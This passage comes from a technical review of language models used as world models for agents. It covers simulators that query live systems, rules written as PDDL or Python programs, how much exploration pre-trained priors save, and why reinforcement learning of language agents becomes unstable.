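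In the experiments, an agent drafts one or more complete attempts at a task inside the simulator and picks the draft it considers most likely to have worked. Only that one runs in the real system. The table gives real success rates with one draft and with 16. The same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is the agent throughout:

| Simulator | Retail service, 1 / 16 drafts | Hardest app tasks, 1 / 16 drafts | Office work across three apps, 1 / 16 drafts |
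|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no queries | 7.0% / 14.0% | 1.6% / 6.2% | 2.7% / 7.1% |
| Trained as a world model, no queries | 36.8% / 62.3% | 7.4% / 13.2% | 14.3% / 33.0% |
| Prompted, with queries | 63.2% / 79.8% | 13.6% / 33.3% | 21.4% / 42.0% |

An untrained model that could look things up was more useful to the agent than the trained simulator, a smaller model related to the Qwen-AgentWorld model that scored highest on AgentWorldBench. Access to facts still matters with a more capable model. With GPT-5.4 and a single draft, the success rate on the retail tasks was 5.3% without queries and 49.1% with them.

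The comparison is uneven because only one simulator had access to the real data. Much of the gain with a single draft presumably comes from plans that contain real order numbers instead of made-up ones. Still, the comparison suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the language model supplies general knowledge of what a refund or a deleted file leads to, and the live system supplies the particulars. This works only where an agent can inspect things without disturbing them, which is easier in a database than in a kitchen with closed cupboards. The simulator must also track its own imagined changes. If an earlier step in a draft deleted a file, the live system still contains that file, but the simulator must treat it as deleted.

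## Can a language model write an environment's rules down as a program?

A language model can write an environment's rules once, as a program that an ordinary computer can run, instead of predicting every step itself. Running the program takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same input, which means it also repeats any mistake in the rules.

### How to open a lunch box

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write rules for a household robot with one arm. They used PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, in which a state is a list of true facts, such as "the box is closed". Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the agent can act, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. In symbols, an agent in state s can take action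 a if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Any fact that the action doesn't mention stays as it was.

The table shows GPT-4's rule for opening a small container, such as a lunch box, translated into plain English. Graduate students who knew PDDL checked the rule.

| Part of the rule | Did the prompt state it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the table | No | Correct |
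| The box is on the table | Yes | Correct |
| The table has a flat, open surface | Yes | Correct |
| The box is of a kind that opens | Yes | Correct |
| The robot's hand is empty | Yes | Correct |
| The box is not on top of something else | Yes, for stackable boxes | Wrongly applied to all boxes |
| The box is closed | No | Correct |
| Nothing is on top of the box | No | GPT-4 left it out |
| Effect: the box is open and no longer closed | Implied | Correct |

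Most of this rule came from the prompt. GPT-4 added two sensible conditions but missed an obvious one, that nothing is stacked on top of the object. It left the same condition out of the rule for picking things up, even though it had already created terms for describing stacked objects.

### Rules from GPT-4 alone

The cooking rules that Xie and colleagues got from GPT-4 are a better test of what a language model knows, because nobody gave the model the physical constraints. GPT-4 wrote more than 2,000 cooking plans of about 20 steps each, with preconditions and effects for every step. People judged 93% of 30 sampled steps reasonable.

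The two small models that Xie and colleagues trained on these plans did less well on new actions. People accepted 77% of their preconditions, 70% of their effects and 63% of the full state changes, again in samples of 30. In 81.5% of cases, the system correctly judged whether an action was possible, compared with 50% for guessing. But the answer key for that test came from GPT-4's own plans, so a mistake that GPT-4 made consistently would count as correct.

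These rules are ordinary sentences, so no conventional program can determine whether "the water is boiling" satisfies "the water is hot". GPT-4 had to make that comparison at every step. The rules can therefore use any wording, but there is no longer a guarantee, as there is with a program, that the same input will always give the same result.

### Fifty-nine errors

Guan and colleagues had language models write rules for 41 actions across household tasks, parcel delivery and tyre changing. GPT-4's rules contained 59 errors, 53 of them in the household setting, while GPT-3.5's contained more than 350. Three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, which a validation program can catch, and the other 56 were factual. Experts explained the factual errors in plain English, for example that food can no longer be picked up once it is mashed, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages.

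The researchers then gave the corrected rules to a conventional planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. They compared it with GPT-4 writing the plans itself:

| Who made the plan | Household tasks solved | Delivery tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told which rules its plan broke | 48% | 33% |
| Conventional planner with the corrected rules | 95% | 100% |

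In the middle row, GPT-4 had the same rules in English in its prompt and received up to eight rounds of feedback. It still often repeated a faulty plan or introduced new errors. Using a separate planner avoids this problem.

However, the 95% depends on the corrections. GPT-4's first rule for slicing food required the food to be both on a cutting board and directly on the furniture. No state satisfies both conditions, so under that rule the robot could never have sliced anything.

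A planner also can't account for anything that the rules' vocabulary can't express. Some of the household requests specified an order, such as fetching a fork before a plate, which the existing vocabulary couldn't represent. GPT-4's plans followed the order even when they failed for other reasons. The conventional planner sometimes did things that were possible but odd, such as putting a knife down on a toaster. And if the vocabulary has no fact for "contains soup", the rules can't predict that opening a tilted lunch box will make a mess.

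### Python programs tested against records

Basic PDDL handles true-or-false facts, while Python can also calculate changing quantities, such as the position of a moving cart or the temperature of a cooling bath. Researchers call a Python program that simulates an environment a code world model. The similarly named *CWM* (2025) is a language model trained on records of running programs to predict what code does.

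In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) replaced the human experts with recorded experience. Their language model reads a description of an environment and writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. The researchers run the program on about ten recorded episodes and compare its predictions with what happened.

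GIF-MCTS uses tree search to look for a better program. Each branch is a call to the language model, which can continue a partial program, repair one that crashes, or revise one given a step that the program predicted wrongly. The search favours programs that predict more of the recorded steps correctly.

These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo. A return of 1 means an agent planning with the program did as well as one planning with the real environment, and 0 means it did no better than random play.

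| Environments | Calls to GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a short list of actions, such as driving a taxi on a grid | 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Twelve with continuous actions, mostly simulated robots | 10 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| A game of fighting monsters | 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| The same game | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.40 is worse than it looks, because the next state, the reward and the end of the episode each count for a third, and a program can score 0.33 without ever predicting the next state correctly. Many of the robot programs scored almost exactly 0.33. The real versions of those environments call a physics simulator, which the generated programs couldn't use.

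Accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness, as Yang and colleagues had argued for step-by-step prediction. In the monster game, a program that was 71% accurate was not much use. Dainese and colleagues point out that final states are rare in the records and that programs often get them wrong, which leaves a planner with no reward to aim for. Yet a program for a four-legged robot was only 33% accurate and still brought a return of 0.69. It presumably got the direction of movement roughly right, but the accuracy score counts only exact matches.

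Running the program is much faster than asking the language model for each prediction. GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 seconds to predict one step of a pole balancing on a cart, while the program took 0.00005 seconds. For a simulated human body, the times were 147 seconds and 0.0001 seconds. None of GPT-4 Turbo's direct predictions in this comparison were correct, but the program for the human body also performed poorly, with a return of 0.01.

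### Hidden cards and closed drawers

Dainese and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state and that nothing happens by chance. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and records of five random matches of each. They had invented four of the games, so no code for those existed online.

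Gemini wrote correct programs for all five games in which players see everything. An agent that searched with these programs beat Gemini when Gemini chose moves directly, and it played about as well as an agent that searched with the games' real code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces this advantage in a study that cost about two dollars in model calls. Its agent won 29 to 1 at Connect Four against the language model that had written the program.

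*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program must contain, including an extra function for games with hidden cards. This function takes what one player has seen and generates a complete game history consistent with it. Lehrach and colleagues tested the function by replaying the generated history and checking that the player would have seen the same things. A function can pass this test but still give the opponent some possible hands too often and others too rarely.

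They tried two conditions, one where the training records revealed the hidden cards afterwards and one where the records never did. The table gives accuracy on new matches for four of the five games.

| Game | Next state, cards revealed | Invented history, cards revealed | Invented history, cards never revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Quadranto (newly invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
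| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 9.5% |

Gin rummy has a scoring phase with several stages, which Gemini had not coded correctly after 500 attempts. The agent that used the program matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. These include gin rummy, but only because Gemini played it so badly.

Card games are an easy case of hidden information because the rules list every card, while nobody has a list of what might be in a kitchen drawer. A program for a kitchen would need outside guesses about the contents, like those GPT-3.5 supplied for finding the apple. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have done little to combine rules in code with predictions from a language model. *CASSANDRA* (2026) partly combines them for worlds that involve chance. It uses code only for the changes that are certain, with separate functions for what an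 action does, when it is possible, and what the environment does by itself, such as paying salaries. When a prediction fails, the language model needs to revise only the function at fault.

### Games without instructions

All these programs started from a description, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, doesn't provide one. An agent sees a coloured grid, has up to seven actions to choose from, and must find out what they do and what counts as winning. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, and 100% corresponds to the performance of people playing for the first time.

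*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early agent that writes a Python model of each game as it plays. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its agent writes a program for the game, checks it against every step so far, and searches inside it for a plan. The agent then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for an agent that used the same language model and could also write code and keep notes. Access to Python therefore doesn't explain the difference.

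To find out what does, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checks against earlier steps | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Ignoring failed predictions lowered performance by 20 points, compared with 14 for replacing the program with prose. In one game, the agent that ignored failed predictions treated refuelling stations as reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

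Stronger language models may need the program less. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a controlled comparison between agents that described the game in text and agents that maintained a program. With GPT-5.5, the text agents beat those that only had to maintain a program. Agents that also had to simplify the program and make it reproduce past observations exactly always came first, though sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text agent finished every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, close to the 43% reduction that Schema achieved with Claude Fable 5. However, the text agents could still write short scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so it may have seen them in training.

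Saving the rules as a program should matter more on long tasks, when notes grow and an agent's context fills up. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms, Schema's agent learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after its context had been condensed at least 20 times, it used the same rule to plan 38 moves through a new ice maze, and every prediction was right. By about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of them.

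### What was already in the language model?

The systems differ a great deal in how much outside help they had:

| Work | Description of the rules | Records of real steps | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Guan and colleagues | Many of the constraints | None | 56 factual errors |
| Dainese and colleagues | Detailed | About 10 episodes | None |
| Lehrach and colleagues | Complete | 5 matches | None |
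| Zeng and colleagues | None | Everything the agent has done | None |

Guan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with only minimal descriptions of the household actions. The rules it wrote had about 45 errors, or two per action. The main test found more errors, 53, but this test used a looser standard. The rules only had to connect the actions sensibly and didn't have to suit a particular robot. GPT-4 in 2023 could evidently write rough rules for most everyday actions, but a planner couldn't safely use them without corrections.

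GPT-4 wrote its program for the monster game mainly from the game's description. In one experiment, Dainese and colleagues supplied only episodes that ended in defeat, and the program still correctly predicted the reward for winning because the description stated it. Remembering published code may have helped in the familiar environments, since some constants in the pole-balancing program matched such code. But it can't explain the success in the monster game or in Lehrach's invented games, which had no published code to remember.

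In ARC-AGI-3, the language model has to discover the rules by playing. It starts with programming skill and a stock of likely ideas, such as keys, mirrors and fuel. These ideas can mislead it. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents treated a new game as though it were one they knew. Checking a program against the record of past steps exposes a false analogy once a prediction fails, but a program can match every past step and still be wrong about a situation the agent hasn't met.

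*ProDVI* (2026) uses programs that nobody has checked against the environment. A language model writes them before the agent has any experience, and the steps they generate are used to initially train the network that estimates future rewards. The agent then learns from the real environment without using the programs again. The programs don't have to be accurate, as long as they give the network a better starting point than random weights.

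## How much exploration does pre-trained knowledge save?

A prior can save an agent an enormous amount of trial and error without being very accurate. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions at each step and gets no reward until it has taken six correct ones in a row. If it chooses the correct actions with probabilities p₁ to p₆, the average number of attempts it needs for one success is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆).

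| How the agent chooses | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| At random | 64 million |
| With a prior that gives every correct step 50% | 64 |
| The same, but one correct step gets only 1% | 3,200 |
| The same, but one correct step gets 0% | never succeeds |
| The same as the row above, but with one action in ten chosen at random | about 10,000 |

An agent that chooses one action in ten at random can still succeed when its prior rules out a step it needs. If the prior is right, the random choices only raise the number of attempts from 64 to 113.

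Rewards along the way can save even more exploration. If the agent got a reward after each correct step and could always return to the point it had reached, choosing actions at random would take about 20 tries per step, or 120 in all.

A language model can therefore help by making the right actions more likely, or by naming intermediate goals to reward. It may draw on knowledge of dynamics, for example that nobody can dig stone with bare hands, or only on knowledge of what people usually do, for example that they keep plates in cupboards. Both kinds of knowledge save exploration, but only knowledge of dynamics is evidence that the language model contains a world model.

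### Fewer actions to try

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) compared learning with and without pre-training. The experiments used a text version of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as going to an object, picking it up or unlocking a door. The agent had six commands, and each room contained eight objects irrelevant to the task. The pre-trained agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. At each step it gave a probability to every command, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights.

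| Agent | Success rate | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, pre-trained | 80% | 250,000 |
| Flan-T5, pre-trained | 90% | about 600,000 |
| Conventional agent that sees the grid directly | almost 40% | 1.5 million |
| Flan-T5 without pre-training | under 20% | 1.5 million |

The last row exaggerates the contribution of knowledge about actions, because a network without pre-training has to learn to read the descriptions while it learns the tasks. But the conventional agent didn't have to read descriptions of the room and was still far slower than the pre-trained one.

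In another test, Carta and colleagues gave the agents useless extra commands, including "sleep" and "think", for a task that only required walking to an object. The extra commands slowed the other agents but not Flan-T5, presumably because it quickly learned to ignore them. This could reflect knowledge of dynamics, such as the fact that thinking doesn't move an agent. But knowledge of what people do when told to go somewhere would be enough to produce the same result.

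Pre-trained weights can also help without any such knowledge. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) started a household policy from GPT-2's weights and trained it to imitate 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome. On familiar kinds of task, the policy succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 91% for one that started from random weights. On new combinations, such as putting a plate in the fridge after training on plates and fridges only separately, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 47%.

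The researchers then replaced every word with an arbitrary other word, so that a request about a fork and a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". This lowered success on new combinations from 22% to 19% with 500 demonstrations and made no difference with 20,000. Most of the benefit therefore came from a general ability to process sequences that GPT-2 had picked up from text, rather than from knowledge of dynamics or human habits. The experiment also involved no exploration, because the demonstrations showed the agent what to do.

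Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, left the language model's weights alone, so any benefit had to come from its suggestions. In ALFWorld, an agent may have up to 50 permitted actions. Yan and colleagues sampled five suggestions from Qwen-1.5 7B and let the agent choose only among those. A small network learned from experience to estimate the future reward Q(s,a) of each action, and the agent chose an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where a smaller α makes it favor the highest estimate more strongly. As the number of suggestions grows, the policy approaches

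π(a|s) ∝ p_LM(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/α),

which combines the language model's opinion of an action, p_LM(a|s), with what the agent has learned about its value.

Sampling several suggestions helps the method work with a mediocre prior. If the language model suggests the right action half the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five suggestions is right. If it suggests the right action 1% of the time, the chance is only 5%.

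On ALFWorld tasks that involve picking up an object and putting it somewhere, Qwen alone succeeded 19% of the time. When values learned from recorded games were used to choose among five of Qwen's suggestions, success rose to 80%. On tasks outside the training set, it rose from 4% to 46%. Qwen's first suggestion was usually wrong, but the right one was often among its first five.

The size of the saving depends on how much data the ordinary method has. Yan and colleagues trained agents only on recorded steps to make a salad in a text version of the cooking game Overcooked. A reward of about 0.4 means the agent chopped the ingredients but didn't deliver the salad, and a reward above 1 means it usually did.

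| Recorded steps | Reward without the prior | Reward with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.19 |
| 12,000 | 0.32 | not reported |
| 24,000 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The prior reduced the data needed by at least 90%, but it gave no lasting advantage, since the ordinary method had caught up by 24,000 steps. Strictly speaking, this saves data rather than exploration. When agents gathered their own experience in ALFWorld, those without the prior made little progress in 1,000 episodes. In all these experiments, Qwen was used to indicate what a person would sensibly do next, without having to predict the result of an action, and the agent learned from experience which of those actions worked.

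### Goals worth reaching

When an environment gives few rewards, researchers often give an agent a novelty bonus for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most novelty is useless. For example, an agent in a house could keep putting the furniture into new arrangements forever.

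Their method, ELLM, describes the agent's situation to a language model and asks what to do next. The agent gets a reward when a description of what it just did is similar enough to one of the suggestions. They tested it in the game Crafter, after making a few things easier and adding many pointless actions, such as eating a zombie. The agent received none of the game's own rewards during this training.

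ELLM's agent reached about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents that sought novelty reached fewer than three. An agent rewarded for every sensible goal reached nine. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and possible. Another 16% defied common sense, 14% didn't fit the agent's situation, and 5% were things the game doesn't allow, such as building a house. A suggestion to build a house reflects knowledge of what people do in such worlds rather than how this one works. That kind of knowledge probably accounts for much of the exploration ELLM saved, although a suggestion to chop a tree also depends on knowing that trees give wood.

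Du and colleagues' other experiment used Housekeep, in which a simulated robot has to tidy a room and the correct places for objects come from a survey of where people would put them. The language model rejected 88% to 94% of wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of right ones. The agent it guided did better than novelty-seeking agents in three rooms out of four, and learned most in the two rooms where the language model recognized the right places best.

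The clearest saving from knowledge of dynamics came in Minecraft, where making one item often requires several others. To make a stone pickaxe, a player has to collect logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, and use it to mine stone. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's Codex for the recipes and required tools of 391 items before training their agent, DECKARD. DECKARD treats these recipes as a hypothesis and corrects them based on what happens in the game. It works toward the next item on the predicted path to its goal and learns a separate policy for each item it has to collect.

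DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with guidance from the language model Codex, compared with 32 million without it. The unguided version learned to collect an average of 15 kinds of item along the way, most of which it didn't need. Only 55% of Codex's recipes were exactly right, or 69% for tools. Many of the errors were in the quantities of ingredients, and these did little harm because the agent collected more than it needed.

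Both versions, however, started from a policy that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so the twelvefold saving from the recipes is for an agent that could already walk around and chop wood.

### Reading the rules first

An agent can also skip training. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 extract the useful information from the paper that introduced the game Crafter. GPT-4 then played the game by answering nine fixed questions at every step, including which objects were nearby, whether the last action had worked and what each possible action required. A program turned the screen into text for GPT-4.

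The game gives one point for each achievement the player unlocks in an episode, out of 22, with small adjustments for health.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 with the paper and nine questions | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3, after a million steps of training | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with only the paper's descriptions of the actions | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 with the paper, asked only for an action | 2.4 |
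| Random play | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 with nine questions but no paper | 0.5 |

DreamerV3, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Crafter, learns its own world model from experience. GPT-4's lead over it in reward could be due to chance, but GPT-4 was clearly ahead on a measure that gives more weight to rare achievements, scoring 27% to DreamerV3's 14.5%. GPT-4 collected iron and made stone tools more than ten times as often as the trained agents. It never placed a stone, which is easy to do by accident, because the paper doesn't mention any benefit in doing so.

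Most of the saving here came from knowing the dynamics, which GPT-4 got from the paper rather than from pre-training. Pre-training let it understand and apply the rules. Without the paper, it did worse than random play.

GPT-4 did know something about such a game. *Mars* (2024) reports that it correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world. Recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, and the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4. But the gap between their results also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 had knowledge about cooking that it did not use when it planned.

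### When the prior is wrong

The language model in ELLM never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent was never rewarded for making one. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. The omission is serious in Crafter, where Wu and colleagues count 11 later achievements that depend on the pickaxe. It corresponds to the case in the opening calculation where a needed step has a probability of zero.

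DECKARD can recover from wrong recipes. The agent prefers items that Codex's recipes recommend, but after a set number of failures it starts exploring from everything it has learned to make. For example, Codex wrongly listed glass as something a player can simply pick up, and the agent found out how to make it and corrected the recipe. Nottingham and colleagues also gave the agent the true recipes with ingredients deliberately added or removed. Even with many such errors, it learned faster than the version without recipes.

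GPT-4 could also discover a missing rule by trial and error. When Wu and colleagues deleted the lines saying that a player must stand near a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, the model failed repeatedly, tried other things, and eventually worked out the requirement. The delay lowered its average reward from 12.3 to 9.4.

Demonstrations can reveal such gaps before the agent starts to play. *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiVE, which has a language model infer rules from a small number of recorded games. DiVE then checks the rules, discards those that fail, and derives more specific advice for the current situation. In Crafter, an agent with these rules earned rewards comparable to those of human players. The agent needs less exploration because it is given the game's dynamics, but the language model inferred those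 dynamics from the demonstrations. Demonstrations would have filled the gap in ELLM's suggestions if at least one player had made a wooden pickaxe, but they can't help with anything that none of the players did.

### General knowledge and a particular world

Even a prior with no outright errors can become less useful as the agent learns, to the point of not helping at all. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the prior–dynamics mismatch. A language model's knowledge of what is plausible is general and fixed, but rewards depend on how one particular environment works and often arrive many steps after an action. An action that sounds sensible may achieve nothing in a particular game, and the model's rating of it won't change on its own.

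Their agent keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart. A small network learns the environment's dynamics from scratch, and the agent uses it to search ahead in the tree described earlier. The language model's preferences enter only at the root of the tree, where the agent really is:

P_root(a) = ½ π_WM(a) + ½ π_LM(a).

Here π_WM is the learned network's preference and π_LM is the language model's. Deeper in the tree, the search uses only the network's preferences, because the imagined situations there are lists of numbers with no description in words for the language model to read.

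In the text game Detective, for example, the agent kept walking north into an empty closet and back south again. The learned network still gave north 59% and west 24%, while the language model gave west 95% and north 2%. Mixing the two gave west about 60% and north about 30%, and the agent got out of the loop. The language model didn't have to predict anything beyond what it could read in the game's text, which said that the closet was of no use and that the rest of the hallway lay to the west.

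With a language model prior, PriorZero reached high scores much sooner in two of four text games than UniZero, the same system without a language model. In Detective, UniZero led early, but PriorZero overtook it later. In Zork, a long dungeon game with dozens of possible actions at each step, PriorZero ended with a higher score.

These gains depended on updating the prior during training. When Xiong and colleagues froze the language model's weights, the model helped early in training, but scores then levelled off, and the final score in Detective was poor. The full system regularly trains the language model on the learned network's estimates of which actions led to reward. By the end of training, the prior reflects data from the environment as well as pre-training.

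The gain was smaller in BabyAI, where a single agent learned 18 kinds of task. The average reward was 0.82 with the language model and 0.79 without it, and both agents learned about equally fast at first. In one kind of task, where instructions locate objects by phrases like "next to", UniZero failed completely while PriorZero scored 0.96. That difference alone would raise the average by 0.05, more than the total gain of 0.03, so the prior probably lowered the reward slightly on some of the other tasks. UniZero lacked an understanding of the instruction here, which is a different kind of knowledge from dynamics or habit.

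Xiong and colleagues also tried replacing the network that predicts the next state with a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. This agent made little progress in Detective, and they conclude that knowledge from text pre-training doesn't carry over to predicting transitions. The evidence for this broad claim is thin, because it comes from a single run with a very small model that received lists of numbers instead of the words it had learned from. The experiment is weak evidence about predictions that a language model makes in text.

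### Do language models explore too little?

A prior reduces the exploration an agent needs but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers often test this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between buttons with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and another 40%. A greedy player tries each once and then always presses the one with the better average. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the good button fails on its only trial and the bad one pays. The player then presses the bad button forever, because its average always stays above the good button's average of zero.

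Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* Most combinations of model and prompt explored too little. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and the prompt summarized its past results. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models also explored too little and often failed to act on their own correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning on their reasoning made them explore more.

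Greediness matters most when the prior is misleading, because the agent then has to try something that seems unlikely to work. *AgentKit* (2024) reports a possible example from Crafter. In its rerun of SPRING, the agent did worse with GPT-4-turbo than with the original GPT-4, although GPT-4-turbo follows instructions more consistently. The paper suggests that a more consistent agent may be more likely to get stuck because it keeps giving the same answer in the same situation. GPT-4-turbo was also worse at spatial reasoning, however, which could also explain the result.

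These results come from older models, and using a language model doesn't always narrow exploration. In Zork, Xiong and colleagues measured how widely the search spread its attempts over the available actions. At first, the prior made the search narrower. Later the search was wider than UniZero's and still scored higher, because the language model kept suggesting alternatives to the actions the learned network rated highest.

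The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the Schema agent's success there also suggests that newer models can explore enough, at least when they have a program to test their theories.

### Priors, algorithms and costs

For decades, researchers in reinforcement learning concentrated on algorithms. In his essay *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew on the success of language-model agents to argue that prior knowledge may matter more than either the algorithm or the environment, and that it can come from training unrelated to reinforcement learning. He added that text provides better prior knowledge for conversation than for controlling computers or playing video games, which are further from what people write on the internet.

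The BabyAI comparison by Carta and colleagues supports him, because the same learning algorithm succeeded with pre-training and failed without it. Other results show how much depends on the method. When Li and colleagues removed the demonstrations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm never completed a VirtualHome task, even with the same policy network. Another method succeeded on 47% of familiar tasks by treating each failed attempt as a success at whatever it had achieved. GPT-4, given the Crafter paper, scored 12.3 points when it worked through nine questions before choosing an action and 2.4 when it had to choose at once. PriorZero's scores fell sharply without the search.

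Counting only steps in the environment also understates the cost of using priors, because it leaves out pre-training and running the language model. Pre-training is enormously expensive, although many users share the cost. Wu and colleagues estimated that playing a game of Crafter with GPT-4 could cost up to $270 at 2023 prices, while the game runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. A PriorZero run of 50,000 steps in a text game took about 35 hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. DECKARD was far more economical because it asked for each recipe only once, before training. Saving steps this way makes sense for a robot or a live website, where each attempt is slow or may do damage, but much less sense for a fast simulator.

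Some of the savings may also come from game guides in the training text. Minecraft's recipes and complete solutions to Zork are widely available online. Wu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 could not have known Crafter, since OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of GPT-4's training data and the game came out after the data was collected. But Crafter is modeled on Minecraft, so much of what players write about Minecraft also applies to Crafter.

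For an agent that only has to play Minecraft, a recipe the model remembers saves as many steps as one it worked out. The difference matters when the rules change. *Mars* used versions of Crafter that changed some of the usual rules. In one type of altered world, an agent whose prompt described the normal game earned less reward than an agent without that description.

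## Do language world models make agent training more stable and less dependent on real experience?

Even when an agent starts with a good prior, reinforcement learning can become unstable later. Runs that differ only in their random seed may end with very different success rates. A policy may improve for a while and then collapse into giving nearly the same response in every situation. An agent may also lose skills, for example by getting worse at shopping tasks after training on household tasks.

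These problems need different tests. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, measured variation between runs and also described an agent that got out of an unproductive run because it had learned to predict observations. Very few studies have tested whether agents lose skills. Some claims of greater stability rest only on a higher final success rate, which an unstable method can also reach.

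### Why agents stop learning

Many recent experiments train language-model agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In WebShop, for example, the agent may get a reward only at the end, for buying the right product. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. This happens in 92% of groups when the agent succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets a mix of successes and failures in 83% of groups.

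A lucky success can also mislead the agent. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.6, while each failure gets −0.4. Every action in the successful attempt is credited, including any pointless ones, and longer tasks have more of these.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) attributes a common kind of collapse to this inability to tell luck from good reasoning. The policy stops exploring and repeats a few cautious responses that bring quick rewards. The attempts in a group then become more alike, so their rewards vary less and the agent has even less to learn from. *RAGEN* (2025) calls this the Echo Trap. In its experiments, agents that played Sokoban or a bandit game improved at first, then collapsed. They collapsed later with PPO than with GRPO. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to estimate future rewards. Agents in WebShop did not collapse with either method,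 probably because their language prior was strong and they earned high rewards from the start.

Collapse can be hard to notice. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose reasoning still looks varied on any one task but no longer depends on which task it is. When rewards vary little, the signal from the task weakens, but the parts of training that restrain the policy regardless of the task do not. To counter this, the paper trains agents on the tasks where rewards vary most.

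Pre-training should help because it raises the success rate at which reinforcement learning begins. Learning to predict observations could also help, since even a failed attempt gives the agent an observation to learn from after every action. The experiments on this idea all used agents built on pre-trained language models, so their results measure what prediction training adds to pre-training, rather than the effect of pre-training alone.

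### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

Many websites give an agent no reliable reward. For example, a form may appear to go through without showing whether each field was filled in correctly. Developers therefore often fine-tune agents to imitate expert demonstrations, but those demonstrations rarely show what happens after a mistake.

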